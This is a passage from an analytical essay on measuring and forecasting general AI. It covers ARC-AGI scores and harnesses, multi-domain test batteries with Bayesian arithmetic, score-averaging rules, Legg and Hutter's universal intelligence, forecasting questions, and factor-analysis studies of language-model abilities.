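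Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning the colours or the name of the test, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. It had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI data in training, though this may not have raised its score much. The public puzzles had been on the internet for years, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages, and knowing the code does not reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

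Very small systems provide better evidence that narrow methods work. In 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. GPT-3 had more than 2,000 times as many parameters. The small model's developers trained it from scratch, so it gained no broad knowledge from a larger model, but it scored above the 24% that won the private test a year earlier. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network at all. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. They also adapted the method to rediscover equations from scientific data, so it has some use beyond puzzles, but the program is clearly not a general intelligence.

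Larger purpose-built systems have nearly caught up with the best general models. Chen's system scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, within five points of the top commercial score, though the two scores come from different hidden sets. It ran offline and used open-source AI, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, which carries the team's press release. On ARC-AGI-3, a team from Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as methods designed specifically for the ARC Prize. A score of 70% or 90% is therefore not enough by itself to determine whether a machine is general.

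A narrow method also led on ARC-AGI-3 before its full release. In a trial contest in summer 2025, Tufa Labs trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then used it to explore as many of those actions as possible. The method scored 12.58% on three hidden games. When the full set came out the following March, the best general language models scored below 1%.

People can also specialise a system through its harness, by building their own understanding of the games into the software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a demonstration harness with as much human knowledge built in as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100% by replaying what people did. For this reason, ARC Prize never reports public-game scores as official results.

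ARC Prize draws a stronger conclusion from an experiment with researchers at Duke University, who built a harness while they had access to only three games. ARC Prize then tested it on the other public games. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% either way. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes this as success on a familiar game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

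The details weaken that reading. The researchers had three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so tr87 does not appear to have been one of them. In that case, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The games also differ in difficulty. Half of the people who tried tr87 finished it, while only two of fourteen finished bp35. The experiment does show that the model could read the grids and play well with the right strategy, but that somebody else had to supply it.

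### Evidence of general ability

General-purpose models, which also write software and answer tax questions, have the top scores in the standard harness. ARC Prize gives them all the same short prompt, telling them only that they are playing a game and should try to win. Their developers may have trained them on similar games, but this should help less on ARC-AGI-3 than on the earlier versions, because the hidden games share few mechanisms with the public ones.

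How the models play has also changed. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by two models that scored below 1%. The models could often see what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole, and they held on to wrong ideas after the evidence contradicted them. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported much better results with a harness that required a model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games, with no change to the model itself. Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which the model did poorly and kept the better score, which somewhat inflates the gain.

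By September a model was doing something similar without such a harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt writes that Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Memorisation can't easily explain this, because the games were hidden and the model had to find out how each one worked. OpenAI may have trained Astra to approach games this way, but forming and testing theories is useful for far more than games, while a rule for continuing number series has little use elsewhere.

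Counting actions leaves out part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, because the score doesn't reflect how much a model practised beforehand. It also leaves out thinking between moves, so a machine can match people in actions and still use far more resources to choose them. Astra's best run on 55 games cost about $19,000, or some $340 per game, while a person in the testing centre received $130 and a few bonuses for trying about nine games.

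The claim of general ability would be more convincing if Astra had improved as much elsewhere. Its ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold in the standard harness, but TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on a broad index of other benchmarks, the same as the model it replaced. It guessed wrongly less often and did better on long office tasks, but did worse on some others, including banking support and scientific programming. The index may not capture the ability to learn from exploration, which ARC Prize set out to measure. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat that ability as a stand-in for all the others.

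ARC Prize also looks to mathematics for support. Faisal reports that its December 2026 review of the year mentions OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The organisers think these proofs required the same abilities as the games, namely working out what to aim for, planning, remembering and exploring. Success on problems so unlike the puzzles is the right kind of evidence, but in mathematics, as in the games, a machine can check whether it has succeeded, which is often impossible in a job such as teaching or management.

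Researchers have disagreed about what a high ARC-AGI score means since systems began to do well on the first version. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether o3's success showed intelligence or a flaw in the test, and concludes that o3 was not AGI. ARC Prize is similarly cautious about its own benchmark. Kamradt says in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, but his own post adds that the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". The ARC-AGI-3 games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals.

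### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal describes its subject as the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a machine to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September the foundation was also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

Training on similar tasks should help less with a task that has no known solution, but such a task is also harder to mark. The ARC-AGI-3 software can detect a win and count the moves, whereas someone has to judge whether an invention is new and any good. Setting a human baseline is also difficult. Ten members of the public can learn a small game in twenty minutes, but few of them would invent anything important in that time, so ARC Prize may have to compare machines with professional inventors or scientists. The fourth version would then define "human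 level" by a different group of people than the third.

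## Does testing many domains solve the problem?

A machine specialised for one test will usually fail a different one. Deep Blue could not work out what a pronoun refers to, and the Perl program with an average IQ could not play chess. The obvious remedy is to give the same machine tests from many domains. A machine that passes them all is much more likely to have broad ability than one that passes only one, provided that no single shortcut works on every test.

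### What five passes are worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much testing many domains can help. Suppose a tester thinks a new machine has a 5% chance of being general, meaning it has the broad ability the tester is looking for. Suppose also that a general machine passes any one test 95% of the time, and that a narrow machine passes 30% of the time because its developers may have built or trained it for that test.

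Out of 1,000 such machines, 50 would be general, and about 48 of them would pass the first test. The other 950 would be narrow, and 285 of them would pass too. Most machines that pass are therefore narrow. If G stands for "the machine is general", then

P(G | one pass) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.14.

Now suppose the machine passes five tests, and that a narrow machine that passes one is no more likely to pass the others. Then

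P(G | five passes) = (0.05 × 0.95⁵) / (0.05 × 0.95⁵ + 0.95 × 0.30⁵) = 0.94.

The probability is so high because a narrow machine would pass all five tests only about once in 400 tries, while a general machine would pass them about three times in four. Failing one of the five tests lowers the probability that a machine is general to 27%, because general machines rarely fail.

The 94% depends on the tests being independent. If all five share a flaw, such as wording that gives away the answer, so that a machine passes either all of them or none, they amount to a single test, and five passes leave the probability at 14%. Real batteries probably fall between these two extremes. The table adds two cases in which a narrow machine has a small chance of having a shortcut for all five tests, while its pass rate on any single test is still 30%.

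| How the five tests are related | Narrow machine passes all five | General machine passes all five | Chance that a machine with five passes is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2% | 77% | 94% |
| 1% chance of a shortcut that works on all five | 1.2% | 77% | 77% |
| 10% chance of such a shortcut | 10% | 77% | 29% |
| In effect one test | 30% | 95% | 14% |

A 10% chance that the tests share a shortcut is enough to remove most of the gain from testing many domains. Adding fifty more tests with the same flaw would not restore it, because a narrow machine that uses the shortcut would pass those too.

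For language models, the most likely shortcut shared across domains is the training data. Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that evidence can look independent when it comes from shared data or related models. If examiners in chemistry, law, history, medicine and economics took their questions from the same few revision websites, a model that had memorised those websites would do well on all five exams.

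Reynolds also explains why more questions of the same kind add little. A model might score well on a set of legal questions because it can reason about law or, equally, because it recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources. Distinguishing between these explanations requires another kind of task, such as looking up the current law and writing a memo with citations.

### Getting the tests to count separately

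Testers should choose domains in which a shortcut for one doesn't help with the others, so that each pass counts as separate evidence. Arithmetic, hearing and long-term memory are a better choice than a set of written exams. The questions should also be kept out of the model's training data, since a model trained on the answers could pass in every domain by recalling them.

The same system must take every test, with no changes in between. Testers can easily break this condition by accident. GPT-5, for example, can answer quickly or think for a long time. A tester who took its speed score from the quick setting and its mathematics score from the slow one would describe a system that nobody can use. News reports make a similar mistake when they credit one model with the work of a company's other models. Around the time OpenAI's president said AGI had been reached, the company disclosed a proof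 about the Navier–Stokes equations. As the AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model had found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra only formalised and checked it.

Even if the questions are held out, developers who know which kinds of test a battery contains can build a specialist for each kind and join them with a "big switch" like the one in the Perl program. A bundle of specialists can therefore pass any published list of tests. In terms of Bayes' rule, this raises the narrow machine's pass rate from 30% to close to 100%. Lengthening the list means building more specialists, but Legg and Hutter object that it also reopens the question of what to test and what to leave out. They make the same objection to a proposal to define intelligence as doing well at a broad range of tasks, because its proposers had not worked out which tasks should count or how to measure their breadth.

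One defence is to keep some of the domains secret, as well as the questions. Another is to use tasks that need several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of following a film, which takes hearing, vision and working memory. A switch that sends the pictures to one program and the sound to another still needs something to combine the results. Developers could build a specialist for films too, but each new specialist costs money, and with enough varied tasks, training one general model becomes cheaper.

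### Ten domains from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues' measure is a battery of this kind, based on the CHC model of human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how they chose the domains. The psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the CHC model lists sixteen broad abilities, and the battery leaves out six of them, mostly physical or sensory ones such as smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, also split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and combined processing speed with reaction speed. Each of the resulting ten domains is worth 10 points, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the total.

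| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
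| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain was in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. In memory retrieval, both models scored zero for avoiding invented facts. One question in that part asks for the key strategy of Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place.

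The battery is a list of task descriptions, not a fixed set of questions. A tester finds the best questions available for each task and judges whether the system can do it. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, and testers can replace questions that have leaked. However, two testers may give the same system different scores, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept. It is a serious one for forecasting, because a higher score from a new tester could be mistaken for progress.

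A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every task, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is a higher standard than having a degree. A graduate who has forgotten calculus, for example, would lose two points. A forecast that waits for 100% will therefore give a date after machines have matched many educated adults. Burnell and colleagues also criticise existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

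*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits the battery with fixing its domains in advance. Nobody can later drop long-term memory from the list because a model they favour scored zero on it. But the paper adds that covering many domains does not show that a system can handle unfamiliar conditions. A model might do well in all ten domains and still struggle when a familiar task comes in an unfamiliar form.

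Hendrycks and colleagues themselves worry about strengths that hide weaknesses, which they call "capability contortions". GPT-5 can hold a very long text in its working memory, so users paste in everything it needs to know about a project, and it seems to remember the project. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks where context builds up over days or weeks. A model that searches the web can also avoid many mistakes without becoming better at recalling what it learned in training. They warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

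In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, though developers had released much stronger models. A forecaster can draw a line through two scores, but needs at least a third to check whether progress has followed that line.

### How to combine ten scores

The 57% is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage. Like a person with severe amnesia, it could learn nothing from one day to the next. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

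Other ways of combining the scores penalise weak domains more. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's scores out of 10 are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, and the one zero makes its geometric mean zero. The minimum, which counts only the weakest domain, is also zero.

A forecaster would see very different progress between the same two models depending on which of these rules they used. The arithmetic mean rose from 27% to 57% in about two and a half years, but the geometric mean and the minimum were zero for both models, which leaves no trend to extend. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had earned one point for long-term memory storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, and its geometric mean from zero to 49%.

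Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that uses a whole family of means. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores for n domains, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average:

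coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

A system with the same score in every domain gets that score for every value of p, while an uneven system's score drops as p falls. Fourati used an earlier version of the ten-domain scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
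| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With one thousandth instead, the geometric mean would be about 31% and the coherence score would rise from 24% to roughly 29%. No memory test is precise enough to tell a millionth from a thousandth, so several points of the final score depend on the choice of replacement number rather than on the machine's ability.

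The result also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. GPT-5's 6 out of 10 for auditory processing combines full marks for transcribing speech with zero for rhythm. Fourati shows that taking a geometric mean within the domain would cut that score from 60% to almost zero, and would cut on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%. He concludes that even 24% is optimistic. One could also conclude that strict averages give lower scores when abilities are divided more finely, since a longer list of small skills is more likely to contain a zero.

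In support of the measure, Fourati notes that the best version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the measure and ARC-AGI-2 test different things and there is no reason to expect their percentages to match. Models have also since scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

Fourati's better argument is that abilities depend on one another. A person who cannot hold a few facts in mind will reason badly, so a severe weakness in one domain limits the others. This is plausible for memory but not for every domain. A deaf adult who scored zero for auditory processing and full marks elsewhere would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but a coherence score of about 38%, and nobody would say this person falls far short of human-level intelligence. An adult who cannot form new memories, by contrast, usually needs help to live. A formula that penalises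 both deficits equally must misjudge at least one of them, so a forecaster has to decide which weaknesses matter for the question at hand.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues' framework avoids the problem of averaging across domains by giving each system a profile that lists its percentile among adults in each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties to work together.

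Percentiles make the domains easier to compare. GPT-5 scores 4 out of 10 for both working memory and visual processing in the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, but these scores could correspond to quite different positions among people. A system that outperforms 40% of adults in each domain would be equally far below the median in both. The framework treats a weakness in any faculty as a sign that the system cannot match human generality, so whether a machine counts as human level depends in effect on its weakest faculty.

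Each faculty needs several tasks that isolate it as far as possible, in varied formats, because an unusual format can raise or lower scores by itself. The questions must stay private, and an independent organisation must check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for machines, because a set of difficult exams would miss those weaknesses in machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of the ten domains, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Leaving speed out would raise GPT-5's average from 57% to 60%.

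A more important disagreement concerns tools. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system achieves, regardless of how, and would test it with its built-in tools. A model that kept a diary and consulted it could then score well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would call at least some such arrangements contortions. For forecasting, it is better to make the tasks long enough to show whether the diary is an adequate substitute for memory. If a system can use its diary to carry on with a month-old project as well as a human colleague would, it doesn't matter much that it lacks a human kind of memory. A month-long task would also expose a diary that fails after three days.

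Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach has awkward results. A model's score will depend on its harness, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, as though picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. If a system has internet access, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of web searching.

The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones, because many of the tests did not exist. To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest in March 2026 with Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. It asked for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps. Entrants had a month to submit their tests, which they could try out on leading models through Kaggle. The prizes totalled $200,000, and results were due on 1 June. But a new test is of little use for forecasting when machines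 will reach human level until a representative sample of adults has also taken it, which is slow and expensive.

### Questions that require one system to pass everything

Forecasters have also built the idea of a battery into the questions they try to answer. On Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when a single system would pass four tests. A typical college-educated person should find all of them easy. The system must:

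- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd-style pronoun puzzles;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from what appears on the screen.

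The question requires a unified system, which rules out a bundle of specialists. For example, the program that solves the exam problems should be able to explain its reasoning, and the program that plays the game should be able to report its progress in words. Results are not averaged, so a perfect exam result cannot make up for failing the game.

The requirement that a single system meet every condition has made a practical difference. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said machines had met three of the four conditions and only the Atari game remained. But he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the exam, which doesn't show that any one system met all three conditions. GPT-3's pass is also doubtful, because it scored about 88% on the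 original pronoun puzzles and the question requires at least 90%.

The wording creates other difficulties. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so it could have the required ability and still not qualify. A judge in the Turing test could identify a model by asking for something its developer forbids. The Atari game, however, may no longer be very hard for models that learn unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in as few moves as people. In October 2025 the question was still open, and the combined estimate of about 1,700 forecasters was 17 October 2027. That estimate reflects both when they expect machines to have the ability and whether they expect anyone to run a test that meets all the conditions.

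Metaculus also has a harder version of the question, with tests that only some people need to be able to pass. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, describes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges ask difficult questions to identify the machine. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference website, the system also needs general robotic abilities, enough to assemble a model of a Ferrari racing car. In March 2026 Longterm Wiki recorded an estimate of September 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters, nearly five years later than the date estimated in October 2025 for the weaker question. A delay in robotics alone would postpone the date.

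### Do human domains fit machines?

All these batteries rely on people's judgement about which abilities matter, and two of them take their domains from research on human minds. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack. Some machines already perceive distances with laser beams or produce detailed images directly. Language models also take in text without seeing or hearing it, which has no human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues include this as a separate ability, and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it.

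Memory is a harder case. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory because the human brain seems to have separate mechanisms for them. Burnell and colleagues doubt that the distinction applies to AI systems, and would measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the human categories and give storage and retrieval alone 20 of their 100 points. If the categories don't fit AI systems, part of GPT-5's low total reflects how the test divides memory. But GPT-5 can't remember yesterday's conversation, which would be a handicap however memory was divided.

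A list based on human abilities can also make machines look better than they are. Because the CHC model describes differences between people, it can miss an ability that everybody has to about the same degree, such as, perhaps, keeping a goal in mind through an ordinary working day. A machine could match people in every domain on the list and still lack such an ability.

The objection is weaker when the aim is only to forecast human-level AI. "Human level" is a comparison with people, so it is reasonable to start from what people can do. But the choice to test faculties instead of tasks still needs defending. If a machine can do everything an office manager does, a low score for auditory rhythm is no reason to deny that it can do the job.

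### A battery with every possible task

In theory, one could avoid choosing domains by testing a machine on everything. Legg and Hutter propose such a measure, called universal intelligence. They describe each task as an environment, a program that receives the machine's actions and returns observations and rewards. An environment could be a game of chess with a reward for winning, a maze or a market. The machine's value in an environment is its expected total reward, which cannot exceed a fixed limit.

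They then add up the machine's values over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the machine, μ is an environment, V is the machine's value in it and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. There are infinitely many environments, so the sum cannot give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple explanations. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit program about one in a billion.

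This measure is the limiting case of testing many domains. A developer cannot build a specialist for each task, because there are infinitely many, so only a system that can learn in a wide range of environments can get a very high score. The measure doesn't depend on human psychology, and it applies to both simple programs and superhuman ones.

Nobody can calculate it, however, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K in every case. The same is true of H in Chollet's formula. If a program could always work out K, someone could use it to write a short program that searched for an environment whose shortest description was longer than a million bits, and then produced that environment. But the short program would itself be a description of the environment, and much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Legg and Hutter suggest testing a machine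 on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that a computer can calculate, such as one that also takes account of how long a program runs, but this would estimate a different quantity.

The measure also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Any general-purpose language can imitate another with a translation program, so changing the language alters K by no more than the length of that program. Mathematicians can often ignore this difference because it is proportionally small for very long programs. Here it matters a great deal, because each bit of difference doubles or halves a weight. A translation program of just 100 characters, or 800 bits, could change some weights by a factor with 241 digits. In a language with a two-bit command for chess, chess would get a quarter of the total weight available, and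 Deep Blue would look like one of the most intelligent machines ever built.

Even with an agreed language, the weights would be poorly suited to forecasting. Filling in a tax form or comforting a friend involves a world that takes a very long program to describe, so these tasks would get almost no weight compared with simple games. Legg and Hutter mention that the measure could be brought closer to human concerns by counting only the length of program needed by someone who already has some background knowledge, such as the contents of Wikipedia. But someone would then have to choose the background knowledge, which is much like choosing the domains.

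## Do machine abilities rise together?

The number of tests a forecaster needs depends on how closely machine abilities rise together. If models that improve at mathematics always improve at law, vision and memory, a few tests can represent the rest. If the domains move separately, each needs its own tests and trend. People's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, which is why a short IQ test is informative. Since 2023, researchers have studied AI models with the statistical methods used on people's scores, treating each model as a person who has taken a set of tests.

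Researchers have mostly found that scores on different tests rise and fall together, at least for language models on the tests they are usually given. They disagree about why, and the reason affects how far a forecaster can rely on the pattern.

### A small example

Suppose four language models take three tests and get these invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Law | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
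|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 90 |

A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. Scores in law and mathematics have a correlation of 0.99, law and chess 0.88, and mathematics and chess 0.81. The models rank in the same order on each test, except that B beats C at chess.

Principal component analysis measures how much of this table a single number per model could reproduce. The researcher first restates each score as a distance from the test's average, in standard deviations, so that all three tests vary equally. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models. Here the weights are nearly equal, so the component is close to a plain average, and it accounts for 93% of the variance. The second component best summarises the remaining variation, which is mostly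 in whether a model is better at chess than one would expect from its other scores.

If the three tests were unrelated, the first component would account for only about a third of the variance in a large sample. When K tests all correlate at about r, its share is roughly

share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K.

The average correlation in the example is 0.89, which gives (1 + 2 × 0.89)/3, or 93%. A dominant first component therefore indicates little more than a high average correlation.

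Spearman's factor analysis excludes the part of each score that is specific to one test, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with those from principal components. With either method, researchers must decide how many factors or components to keep. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only those that are larger than random data of the same size would produce.

### What the studies found

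Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next words of a text). The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, but a second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same factors.

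A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found a single dominant factor. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, modelled on human abilities, but found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading. The higher correlation may come partly from the length of the tests, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable. On the shorter tests alone, the average correlation was 0.63.

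In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal components and also found that one was dominant. Together with a second component for reasoning and a third for programming, it explained about 97% of the variance.

These three studies covered models that are now old, but later studies found a similar pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed thousands of openly available models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used major releases from 2019 to 2025. The most current study is *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu fixed his hypotheses in advance and used a copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026.

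| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (82% for all three) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
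| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different settings for how long they reason.

### One factor or eight?

The number of factors depends partly on the researcher's choices. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including ethical judgement, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variance, a rule that tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. They also required the factors to be uncorrelated, which tends to split a general factor among several narrower ones. Their result therefore does not rule out a strong general factor in the same data.

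The number of factors a researcher finds also depends on the choice of tests. Using only mathematics exams will produce one factor, but adding tests of hearing and drawing may produce more. The *ADELE technical blog*, which is about a method of evaluating AI, attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and findings of one partly to test collections that cover too few abilities.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after the first component. The first component explained about half of the variance, less than in most of the other studies. The second was only just larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at tasks such as operating a computer and weak at vision and advanced mathematics.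 The analysis calls this second component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

Claudiness is small, but its likely cause matters for forecasting. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic focused on coding and computer tasks, and that this is why its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If so, progress in one domain gave only limited help in another.

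### How much is due to size and date?

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so differences in size could produce a general factor. Kearns estimated how each score depends on a model's number of parameters and removed that effect. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size. In his preferred analysis, which adjusts for size, two factors replace it, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But he also rescaled the scores in that analysis, and when he rescaled them without adjusting for size, he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split because of the rescaling rather than the adjustment for size.

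Leading companies no longer publish the size of most models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When he removed the effect of date from every test, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are consistent with anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that a similar adjustment reduced the first factor's share of total variance from 90% to 77%.

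Adjusting for date also removes real progress, as Zhu points out, since newer models are better partly because of better methods and data. Forecasters want to know about that progress, so the unadjusted figures are not wrong, but they can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon measurements, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so a high correlation between two tests shows only that scores on both rose over those six years. It does not show that a model unusually good at one test for its date will be unusually good at the other.

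*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have begun to specialise. Its share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the next six months. With so few models, the difference could be chance. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and random errors count for more as scores approach the maximum, which would lower the correlations even if no company had specialised.

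The study's other evidence is that most of the correlations left after removing the first component were negative, with an average of −0.24. The study's interpretation is that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But removing the first component produces negative correlations even without such a trade-off. That component is nearly an average of the five tests, and a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. Five numbers that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of −0.25.

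### Models are not independent subjects

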